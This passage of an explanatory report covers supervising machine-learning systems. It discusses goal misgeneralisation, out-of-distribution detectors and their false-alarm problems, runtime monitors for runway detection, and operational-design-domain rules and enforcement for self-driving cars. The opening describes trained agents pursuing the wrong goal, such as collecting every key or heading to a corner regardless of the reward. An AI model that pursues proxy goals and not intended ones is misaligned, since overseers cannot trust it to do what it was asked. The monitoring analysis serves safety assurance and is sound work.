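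*Institutional AI* (2026) describes two more cases from this research. An agent trained in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, which needed keys to open chests, was trained where chests were twice as common as keys. When keys were twice as common as chests, it collected every key, although it could use only half.

Random variation in training doesn't necessarily stop an agent from learning the wrong goal. If an agent is meant to collect a coin, and the coin lies at the end of the level in 99 out of 100 training levels, an agent that always runs to the end still earns about 99 per cent of the possible reward. Training that maximises average reward therefore does little to correct this behaviour. Training can instead minimise regret, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and what the agent earned.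 Regret is greatest on the levels where the agent misses the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that, in theory, a policy that minimises the worst-case regret avoids the problem, while one that comes close to the best average reward may not. In grid-world experiments, standard randomised training produced goal misgeneralisation. Regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

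These are small artificial worlds, and nobody can yet tell a system's aims from its training data. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a prediction problem, and tests agents from over 100 training pipelines in more than 250 unfamiliar environments each. Robot arms already show a similar split between skill and purpose. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) found that in harder tests, robots were much more reliable at picking up an object than at picking up the one they were told to. In the Apple trials, π0.5 sometimes grabbed the hammer when told to pack every tool except the hammer. The cause may be poor understanding of language rather than a mistaken aim, but a supervisor faces the same difficulty either way.

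A supervisor who watches for collisions, hesitation or clumsy movements would see nothing wrong when a robot packs the hammer neatly. The supervisor has to know the instruction and check the result to notice the mistake. Software that flags unfamiliar input may not help much either, because the hammer, the bin and the other tools can all be familiar.

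## How well can software detect unfamiliar input?

A system that works badly in unfamiliar conditions would be easier to supervise if it could signal when it was in them. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the system's training data, and they have built many detectors for such inputs. These detectors often score well in tests but can still produce mostly false alarms in use. Also, unfamiliarity is not always what a supervisor needs to know about.

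### Three targets for a monitor

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors into three kinds by what they look for. The first checks whether the system has left its declared operational design domain (ODD), the second checks whether the input is unlike the training data, and the third looks for signs that the model is giving a wrong answer, whatever the cause. Any one of these problems can occur without the other two.

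Dario and colleagues studied software that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. They found that only about 64 per cent of the 12,212 images in a public training set lay inside the declared range of positions and angles. A model trained on the whole set might do well on a picture taken from slightly too far to one side, because it had seen many like it, even though the aircraft was outside its declared domain.

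*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, gives an example of harmless unfamiliar input. A robot learns to avoid obstacles in buildings with white ceilings and then enters one with a black ceiling. If its declared domain covers ordinary buildings with either colour of ceiling, the robot is within that domain, and the colour does not affect its task. A detector that compares whole images could still raise an alarm.

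The same review describes a traffic sign that appears in a car's training data but that the model misidentifies because of how its developers tuned the training. Since the sign is in both the training data and the declared domain, neither of the other two monitors would be expected to react.

### How a detector scores an input

Most detectors turn each input into a single number and raise an alarm when the number crosses a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold using familiar data, for example so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of it.

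The simplest method uses numbers that an image classifier already produces. The classifier gives each class a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(score of k) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

Suppose an image scores 4 for "car", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "bus". The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which total 58.3, so "car" gets a probability of 54.6 / 58.3, or 94 per cent. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses the highest of these probabilities as a detector, with a lower value marking the input as more suspicious.

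They also warned against reading this probability as real confidence. When shown random noise, their classifier for handwritten digits gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91 per cent. The probabilities still helped separate digits from noise, because real digits tended to get even higher ones. Given one digit and one noise image, the detector picked out the noise about 90 per cent of the time.

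Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, which throws away information. If the image had scored 1, −2 and −3, "car" would still get 94 per cent, even though nothing in the image matched any class strongly. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the missing information:

energy = −log(sum of exp(score) over all classes)

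The energy is −4.07 for the first set of scores and −1.07 for the second, and higher energy suggests that the input is unfamiliar. In a pair of real images from the paper, a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar picture of a house number had nearly identical top probabilities, 1.00 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

Liu and colleagues tested both scores on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. With thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, the softmax detector let through 51 per cent of unfamiliar images on average, and the energy detector let through 33 per cent. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) compared three networks and found that softmax worked best on one, energy on another, and the highest raw score on the third.

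Another family of detectors measures distance. Before a network scores the classes, it turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and images of the same class usually end up close together. Let z be the features of a new input, μ the average features of a class, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance, squared, is

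d = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

and the detector uses the smallest d over all classes. Dividing by the covariance means that a deviation counts for more in a feature that rarely varies. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another, independent of it, has a standard deviation of 5, a deviation of 5 units gives d = 25 in the first and only d = 1 in the second.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) extends this approach. At each layer of the network, its method finds the nearest class, alters the input very slightly to bring it closer to that class, and measures the distance again. It then combines the results from all layers using learned weights. Nearest-neighbour detectors are simpler and measure the distance from z to the closest training examples. They don't assume that each class forms a neat cluster, but they have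 to store the training features and search through them.

Ensemble detectors train several networks on the same task and look for disagreement. Researchers measure the uncertainty of a prediction by its entropy, which is 0 bits when one class is certain and 1 bit when two classes are equally likely. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of each prediction + disagreement

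Suppose two networks each give "cat" and "dog" 50 per cent. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, as does each network's own prediction, so the disagreement is zero. The picture is probably ambiguous. If one network is certain of "cat" and the other is certain of "dog", the average prediction is still 50–50, but the full 1 bit of entropy comes from disagreement. An ensemble detector treats the second case as a sign of unfamiliar input.

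Generative models learn p(x), the probability density of the training data, and a detector can then reject any input with a low density. This seems to be the most direct approach, but it has gone wrong in practice, as described below.

### AUROC, FPR95 and the rarity of real surprises

Papers on these detectors mostly report two figures. One is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing scores 50 per cent and a perfect detector scores 100.

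The other figure, FPR95, describes performance at a single threshold and has two definitions. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) sets the threshold to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar inputs and reports the share of familiar ones that raise a false alarm. Liu and colleagues set it to accept 95 per cent of familiar inputs and report the share of unfamiliar ones that are wrongly accepted. Their 33 per cent therefore means a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and a 67 per cent detection rate. A buyer who compares two products by this figure needs to know which definition each maker used.

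Neither figure takes account of how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose that 1 camera frame in 1,000 is truly unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of these frames with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. This is much better than the energy detector did on CIFAR-10. Out of 100,000 frames, 100 are unfamiliar and the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises an alarm on 5 per cent of the 99,900 familiar frames, which is 4,995 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

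95 / (95 + 4,995) = 1.9 per cent

Real alarms look the same as false ones, so a supervisor would have to check about 54 of these alarms to find a real one, which would take nine minutes at ten seconds each. At ten frames per second, alarms would arrive every two seconds on average, though they would come in bursts because neighbouring frames look alike. The supervisor would soon learn that ignoring an alarm is the right decision 98 times out of 100. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false positives slow a system down and lead operators to distrust it.

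For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the developer would have to cut the share of familiar frames that trigger false alarms from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Requiring two detectors to agree would help if their mistakes were independent. Together they would then catch 90 per cent of unfamiliar frames and wrongly flag 0.25 per cent of familiar ones, so about a quarter of their alarms would be real. But detectors that rely on the same network tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would probably be smaller.

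The same detector is far more useful where surprises are common. If 1 frame in 20 is unfamiliar, half of its alarms are right. In a new city, an operator could therefore send alarms straight to a person, while on familiar routes it could use them only to select recordings for later review. The detector's usefulness also depends on what an alarm triggers, because a false alarm that slows a car slightly for a second does much less harm than one that stops it in traffic or interrupts a supervisor.

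Hendrycks and Gimpel recognised this weakness of AUROC and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision (the share of alarms that are right) across thresholds. In one of their image tests, where 73 per cent of the inputs were unfamiliar, the AUROC was 91 per cent and the precision measure was 96 per cent. In a test on news stories, where only 4.5 per cent were unfamiliar, the AUROC was 92 per cent but the precision measure was only 56 per cent. Even 4.5 per cent is far more than a system on a familiar route would normally meet.

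### Foreign images that look more likely than familiar ones

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a generative model called Glow on the CIFAR-10 photographs and then tested it on pictures of house numbers. They measured probability in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more likely image under the model. The training photographs averaged 3.39 and new photographs from the same collection averaged 3.46, but the house numbers averaged 2.39. A detector that rejected the least likely images would therefore have rejected photographs and accepted house numbers.

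Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem. It also appeared when the researchers trained models on pictures of clothing and tested them on handwritten digits, and when they trained models on faces and tested them on house numbers. But a model trained on house numbers did not rate the CIFAR-10 photographs as more likely than house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect partly to the variance of the images. Roughly, the pixels of the house-number pictures vary less, which places these pictures near the densest part of the model's distribution, where few real photographs lie. An input can have a high density without being typical, as a biased coin shows. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But someone who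 saw 100 heads in a row would rightly suspect a different coin, because vastly more sequences have about 60 heads.

A more accurate model of familiar data doesn't necessarily detect unfamiliar input better. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. The most accurate model of the familiar data is centred on 0, so it treats −3 as just as suspicious as 3. But −3 almost certainly comes from the familiar group, because it is even further from the centre of the unfamiliar group. A very inaccurate model, centred far below 0, would rank the inputs correctly, treating higher numbers as more suspicious. The AUROC is about 86 per cent for the accurate model and 92 per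 cent for the inaccurate one. Detection depends on the ratio between an input's probability under the unfamiliar data and its probability under the familiar data, and a model of the familiar data estimates only the second.

### Can training on familiar data ever be enough?

The best-known impossibility results also rest on that missing half. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when an algorithm that trains only on familiar data can learn to detect unfamiliar data. They consider a set of possible situations, each a pairing of familiar and unfamiliar data, and a set of possible detectors. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training examples, can perform as close as one likes to the best detector in the set in every situation.

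Their first result is that, except in trivial cases, no algorithm can learn the best detector from training data if every possible situation is allowed, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. Suppose a grey patch in a camera image could be fog, which is in the training data, or smoke, which isn't. The best detector accepts the patch if fog is much more common than smoke, and rejects it if smoke is more common. The training data are the same in both situations because they contain no smoke, so no algorithm can learn from them which detector to choose.

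Fang and colleagues showed that even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is not learnable under some fairly ordinary conditions. Any finite set of training examples leaves gaps, which could contain either kind of input. For detectors based on standard fully connected networks, they proved that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because each pixel takes a limited number of values, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee probably has little practical value.

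Fang and colleagues also found that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ in both content and style. They recommend designing different algorithms for different scenarios rather than expecting one to work everywhere. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* by Fang, Li and Liu (2024), applies the theory to the measures researchers commonly use and repeats that some conditions of the impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

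Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use a weaker definition of learnability than Fang and colleagues did, letting the number of training examples needed depend on the data instead of fixing it in advance. Even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee that detection is learnable, which disproves a conjecture from the earlier work. But detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input lies at least some known distance from all the familiar ones.

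Their method accepts an input only if no situation consistent with the training data would make it unfamiliar. If the minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is known, the method accepts whatever lies within that distance of a training example and rejects everything else. This is a nearest-neighbour detector, which engineers already use, so the theory gives some support to existing practice. Detection is also learnable without a minimum distance if the two groups don't overlap and the density of one varies smoothly enough.

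If the familiar data can spread without limit, nobody can tell a regulator in advance how many examples will be enough. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain a fixed number when the familiar data fit inside a region of known size. A tightly declared operating domain could supply such a limit, at least for quantities like position and speed. The minimum distance is much harder to specify or verify for raw camera images.

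### Do common methods answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues make a different objection, which would apply even if the theory were more favourable. A classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. Some detectors use its probabilities to test whether it is uncertain which class to choose, and others test whether its features for the input are unusual. Li and colleagues argue that neither test is the same as testing whether the input comes from a different distribution.

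In one test, researchers trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95 per cent accuracy, then showed it pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped almost completely. A Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 53.7 per cent, barely better than chance.

Detectors based on uncertainty struggle to tell ambiguous familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Many photographs in the ImageNet collection show several things with valid labels, such as a desk with both a keyboard and a mouse, so classifiers' predictions for them are uncertain. When Li and colleagues tested how well detectors separated such photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 60 per cent. With thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, these methods also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images on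 average across 14 networks.

As the training data grow, the predictions of the networks in an ensemble become more similar. This can happen even for inputs unlike anything in the data, which makes those inputs harder to detect. In a small test of an approximation to this method, detection got worse as the researchers added familiar examples. A company that collects more data to make its cars safer could therefore weaken this kind of detector.

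One approach is to train the detector on examples of unfamiliar input. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal energy detector trained in this way is equivalent to a classifier that separates the familiar data from the outliers chosen for training. That is much closer to what the detector needs to do. In the CIFAR-10 test, such training reduced the share of unfamiliar images that the energy detector let through from 33 to 3 per cent.

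Li and colleagues answer that the benefit of training on outliers depends on how closely they resemble the unfamiliar objects the network later meets. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In a separate experiment, training on outliers also lowered a network's accuracy by over 10 per cent on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. That loss outweighs the benefit for a car, which ought to keep recognising pedestrians in rain.

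Larger models trained on more varied data are another possible solution. Hodge and colleagues cite work in which CLIP, a model trained on images and text, was over 90 per cent accurate at detecting unfamiliar images that closely resembled familiar ones. But CLIP was given the names of the unfamiliar classes, which a developer often can't list in advance. Li and colleagues agree that broad training generally helps. They also estimated a limit on how well each network could detect unfamiliar images by training a simple classifier on its features for both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do. Even with a very large model trained on internet-scale data, this classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a difficult test. A more flexible classifier might have done somewhat better, so the limit is approximate.

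The most convincing defence of these methods is that they may be suited to detecting errors rather than unfamiliar input. Dario and colleagues argue that any detector that reads a model's features or outputs is in effect an error detector, even if its inventors called it an OOD detector. Flagging an ambiguous photograph is useful for catching mistakes, even though it counts as a false alarm when the goal is to detect unfamiliar input. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline ranked correct CIFAR-10 answers above wrong ones 93 per cent of the time. This defence doesn't cover confident mistakes, such as a dog that the network can't distinguish from a cat. But it suggests that developers should test such detectors on the model's errors and stop advertising them as detectors of unfamiliar input.

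### Three monitors on a landing approach

Dario and colleagues tested all three kinds of monitor on the same task, finding a runway in a picture. After removing the training images outside the declared domain, they trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. They counted the detector as wrong on an image if it missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there.

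The domain monitor compared the aircraft's position and angle with the declared limits, such as 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and no more than 4 degrees to either side. It could not check the weather because the dataset did not record it. The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (here, how varied the pixels are) and rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images. The error monitor recorded the detector's internal values each time the detector correctly found a runway in training, grouped similar values together and drew a box around each group. It rejected new images whose values fell outside the boxes.

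The table gives each result as a percentage of all test images, except for the last column, which follows from the others.

| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Wrong images missed | Correct images rejected | Share of rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| Declared domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| Unlike training data | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Signs of error | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
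| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since together they rejected 48 per cent of the wrong images. But they also rejected 41 per cent of all images, and discarding that many at random would have removed about 41 per cent of the wrong ones. The object detector was wrong on 20.2 per cent of images, so a monitor that rejected images at random would be right about 20 per cent of the time. The last column shows that the domain monitor and the OOD monitor did hardly better than that, and only the error monitor was clearly better than chance at finding errors.

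This comparison is a little unfair to the other two, which were not designed to predict errors. An aircraft can be outside its declared approach path even when the software finds the runway. But the operator still loses the image, and pilots would not tolerate a landing aid that rejected nearly a third of all images while it was working properly. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

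In a second experiment they degraded the test images with brightness changes, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The OOD monitor caught far more errors than in the first experiment, but it also rejected many images that the object detector had got right. Under medium defocus blur it rejected every image, although the detector was wrong on only 42 per cent of them. In the heaviest fog it rejected about 95 per cent of images, although the detector was still right on 71 per cent of them. Medium frosted blur apparently changed the four properties much less. Under that blur the detector was wrong on 39 of every 100 images, and the monitor let through 33 of those 39.

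The error monitor did worse on the degraded images. With the heaviest noise, the object detector was wrong on 82 of every 100 images, and the monitor caught only 5 of those errors. Dario and colleagues point out that the disturbances affecting a model also affect a monitor that depends on the model's internal values. They recommend rejecting clearly abnormal images first and using the error monitor on the rest. The results come from one small detector and simulated damage, and a better OOD monitor than one based on four image statistics might do well in both experiments.

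### What a detector can add to a safety case

Given these results, an alarm for unfamiliar input is weak evidence on its own that a system is safe. Hodge and colleagues consider how out-of-distribution detection could support a safety case at each stage of development.

The review recommends that specifications state a maximum false-positive rate at a given detection rate instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". Given the base-rate calculation, it would probably also help to state how often unfamiliar inputs are likely to occur and how many alarms an hour the operator can handle.

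Engineers can use detectors to look for gaps in the training data while they assemble it. If a detector trained on the collected images flags wet roads at dusk as unfamiliar, and the declared domain includes them, the team needs more images of them or a narrower domain. Detectors can also flag images that don't belong in the set or that have the wrong label. False alarms matter much less at this stage, because nobody has to respond within seconds and a needless check takes only some of an engineer's time.

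During testing, detectors can help find where in the domain the model performs poorly, and their results can be part of the release criteria. After release, an alarm can bring in a person or trigger a safer operating mode. According to the review, a blurred sign and an entirely new sign may need different responses, so a single "unfamiliar" signal is often too crude.

Hodge and colleagues also criticise research that treats "familiar" as meaning "safe". A system can operate safely in unfamiliar conditions, but its safety case cannot show that it will. A high detection rate does not establish that the whole system is safe, because safety depends on what happens after an alarm or a miss. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers report how long a detector takes to run, and even fewer give the worst case, although a car needs the result before it reaches an obstacle.

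Detectors may be more reliable at detecting slow changes than at judging single frames. The review recommends watching for trends, such as plants growing around a farm robot, as well as individual surprises. Suppose a detector normally raises an alarm on 5 per cent of frames, and this rises to 8 per cent over 10,000 frames recorded at separate times. Chance alone would typically move the rate by only about 0.2 percentage points, so the surroundings or the sensors have almost certainly changed, even if most of the individual alarms are false. Engineers can then collect new data, retrain the model and revise the safety case without a supervisor having to judge thousands of separate alarms.

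## How do the rules say where a car may drive itself?

Rules for self-driving cars mostly start with the operational design domain (ODD), the maker's written list of conditions in which the car may drive itself. Detectors of unfamiliar input instead look for what is unlike the training data, which is difficult partly because nobody can list everything that might be.

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard by the engineering body SAE. It describes the ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the "requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics".

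J3016 also sorts automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the car does all the driving inside its domain, but a person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over, and a Level 5 car would have no domain limits.

### A small domain for a robotaxi

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that SAE never defines "operating condition" or "restriction", so two engineering teams can read the same domain differently. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), usually called ISO 34503, provides a shared vocabulary under three headings. Scenery covers whatever stays in one place, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. It includes drawbridges, which open but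 don't change location. Environmental conditions cover weather, particles in the air, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself, including its speed.

A company running robotaxis in one city might declare the domain below. The service is invented, but the limits for rain and speed come from examples in the ISO standard.

| Heading | Condition | Permitted |
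|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Area | One mapped city district |
| Scenery | Road type | Distributor and local roads, but no motorways or slip roads |
| Scenery | Roadworks | None in the car's lane |
| Environment | Rain | Below 2.5 mm per hour |
| Environment | Snow | None |
| Environment | Visibility | At least 150 metres |
| Environment | Light | Daylight, or night with street lighting |
| Dynamic elements | Car's speed | Up to 70 km/h in the dry, 40 km/h in rain |
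| Dynamic elements | Other road users | Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians |

Under the ISO standard, a domain that includes a broad category also includes everything the standard lists beneath it. If the company had written only "rain", it would have declared its taxis fit to drive in a cloudburst. Shakeri suggests a similar default, called the permissive assumption, which allows every value of any condition that a domain leaves out. The table does not mention smoke, so under this default the taxis may drive through smoke of any thickness.

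DGITM's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), a paper from the French government's transport directorate, adds that the system must be able to measure and observe each condition in its domain, if necessary with help from equipment outside the vehicle. The paper therefore excludes conditions the system can't detect. This is sensible by itself, because a car can't respect a limit it can't check, but it has a perverse result when combined with the permissive assumption. If a car has no smoke sensor, smoke is left off the list and then counts as permitted because it isn't listed. Shakeri notes that stricter defaults are possible. But forbidding everything unlisted would probably stop every trip, since any street contains something the list leaves out.

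DGITM also leaves individual hazards, such as a cyclist swerving, out of the definition of the domain. If a car with a driver on call could handle some hazards and not others, the driver would have to know which, and might have to take over without warning. The domain therefore limits the setting in which the car may drive itself, and the car has to handle whatever traffic does there.

### Checking the domain while driving

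Shakeri turns the written list into something a computer can evaluate. Each condition is an attribute, such as road type, with a set D of possible values. The operational domain (OD) contains every possible combination of values:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

The ODD is the part of this set that satisfies the maker's specification. In Shakeri's example, the specification has three statements:

(road = motorway) AND (pedestrian present = false) AND (speed < 60 km/h)

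The current operational domain is the combination of values that the sensors measure at the car's present time and place. ODD monitoring means checking whether those values satisfy the specification. At 55 km/h on a motorway with no pedestrians, all three statements are true. If a pedestrian appears, the second becomes false and the car is outside its ODD.

The robotaxi's speed limit depends on the rain. Shakeri leaves conditional rules to later work, but the notation already has "not" and "and", which are enough to write this one:

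NOT (rain > 0 AND speed > 40 km/h)

A taxi driving at 45 km/h on a dry street satisfies this rule. When it starts to rain, the taxi is outside its domain until it slows down. If the rain exceeds 2.5 mm per hour, the taxi is outside its domain even if it slows down.

The logic depends on accurate sensor readings, and Shakeri leaves measurement error as an open problem. Suppose a rain sensor's readings scatter around the true rate with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm per hour. When the true rate is 2.8, about 27 per cent of readings fall below the limit of 2.5 and so miss that the car has left its domain. Setting the alarm at 2.0 instead would cut the misses at 2.8 to about 5 per cent. But in rain of 2.2 mm per hour, which is inside the domain, about 66 per cent of readings would then be false alarms.

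Waiting for more readings reduces both errors but takes longer. The ISO standard lets makers include a duration in a boundary, for example by allowing up to two minutes of heavy rain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which covers cars that park themselves, makes a similar allowance for positioning errors. A car that wrongly appears to have left its domain may continue once the system confirms that it is still inside. These cars drive at no more than 30 km/h, so a short period of doubt is less dangerous than on a motorway.

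Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe what happens when a car crosses the boundary of its operational design domain without detecting it. The car may keep driving normally, but if something then fails, whether its emergency stop works could depend on luck, because the stop wasn't designed for these conditions. A car near the boundary might also cross it many times without registering any of the crossings. A company that counts how often its cars report leaving their domain would miss these crossings, so a low count could reflect good driving or poor monitoring.

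Weather makes such cases more likely because it can degrade the sensors meant to recognise it. DGITM points out that definitions of the domain assume perception is working normally. Fog, rain, changes in brightness and equipment failures undermine that assumption.

### At the boundary, with and without a driver

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's requirements for cars that need no driver. The car must recognise the conditions under which it may drive itself, including rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and the category of road. It must also anticipate when it will leave those conditions and respond when one of them no longer holds.

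When the car reaches the boundary, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition. It should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared and stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road. From 70 km/h, a car braking at that rate stops in about 47 metres. The car may set off again only after it has checked, or an operator has confirmed, that the reason for stopping has gone.

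A car with a driver on call can hand over control instead. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. The car asks the driver to take over and keeps driving while it waits. If the driver doesn't respond, it begins to stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to brake at 4 metres per second squared. To stop before the boundary of where it may drive itself, the car would have to foresee that boundary from more than half a kilometre away. That is easy when the boundary is the end of the motorway, which is on the map, but often impossible when it is a bank of fog.

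The driver on call lets the trip continue past the boundary, if awake and ready. A driverless car depends less on anyone's readiness, but it stops whenever it leaves its domain, possibly in an awkward place. The ISO standard also allows either kind of car to keep driving in a lower-performance mode.

The EU regulation does not allow a remote operator to drive the car. The operator can ask the car to stop, or confirm a manoeuvre that the car proposes while stationary. After an emergency stop, the operator can also have it move to a better place at up to 6 km/h. A separate German regulation permits remote driving.

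Brettin and colleagues argue that remote help can leave a car with no reliable fallback. In their example, a car reaches roadworks outside its domain and calls an operator, who starts guiding it through, but the connection fails halfway. The car then has to stop safely by itself in conditions it was not designed for. Braking in a straight line may not be safe. In an earlier simulation of an urban road by some of the same researchers, a human-driven car following behind was likely to hit the braking vehicle.

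The proposed solution is a separate ODD for remote operation, limited to conditions in which the vehicle can use a dedicated system to reach a minimal risk condition without any connection. A company would then no longer have to prove that a mobile network it doesn't control will never fail. But if the stopping system couldn't handle roadworks, they would remain off limits even with an operator available, so there would be a limit to how far remote help could extend where a car may drive. The proposal is conceptual, and building a system that stops safely in difficult places may be nearly as hard as building one that drives through them.

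German law requires a driverless car to put itself into a minimal risk state when it reaches the limits of its operating range. Brettin and colleagues find it unclear whether the car may instead call for help and carry on.

### Williston and the dispute over enforcement

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The car was using Autopilot, a Level 2 system. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

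In its manual, Tesla told owners to use Autopilot's steering on highways with limited access, where traffic does not cross. But it left drivers to enforce that limit, and nothing stopped the driver near Williston from switching Autopilot on along a road with ordinary junctions. In its 2017 report, the NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention. It found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods. It recommended that Tesla and five other makers build in safeguards that limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

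The NTSB can only make recommendations, and in 2021 its chair complained that Tesla had still not formally replied. After a similar fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, however, Tesla had told investigators that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where conditions are acceptable.

This argument has some merit, because a Level 2 driver is supposed to watch at all times and may judge a road better than an outdated map does. But SAE's definition of the ODD covers every driving automation system, including those at Level 2. Road type is also one of the easiest conditions to enforce, since a car with satellite navigation and a map can look it up. General Motors launched its Super Cruise system in 2017 for use only on highways it had mapped. The driver near Williston had his hands on the wheel for only about 1 per cent of the time, so his case gives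 little reason to expect drivers to make up for the missing check.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US vehicles, after the road-safety regulator NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla's software update added more prominent alerts and extra checks, including some for roads other than controlled-access highways, but it did not limit the steering function to those highways.

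NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024 after finding at least 13 fatal crashes to which foreseeable misuse had apparently contributed. It immediately opened another into whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars had crashed. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Eight years after Williston, drivers could still use the system outside its intended roads. The agency later investigated how Tesla's Full Self-Driving software handles glare and dust, which is a harder kind of limit because a map can't show where the sun will blind a camera.

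### The law in December 2026

The main new rules are common requirements for automated driving systems, which the United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations adopted on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the systems must drive at least as well as a competent human. Makers must have an audited safety management system, provide evidence from simulations, test tracks and real roads, and continue monitoring after release. The vehicles must also record safety-relevant data.

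The requirements exist in two legal forms. One is UN Regulation No. 185, which falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It covers cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules. The regulation is not yet in force. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, countries have six months to object. The regulation will be considered adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of them object. That suggests a date at the end of January 2027, and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives January.

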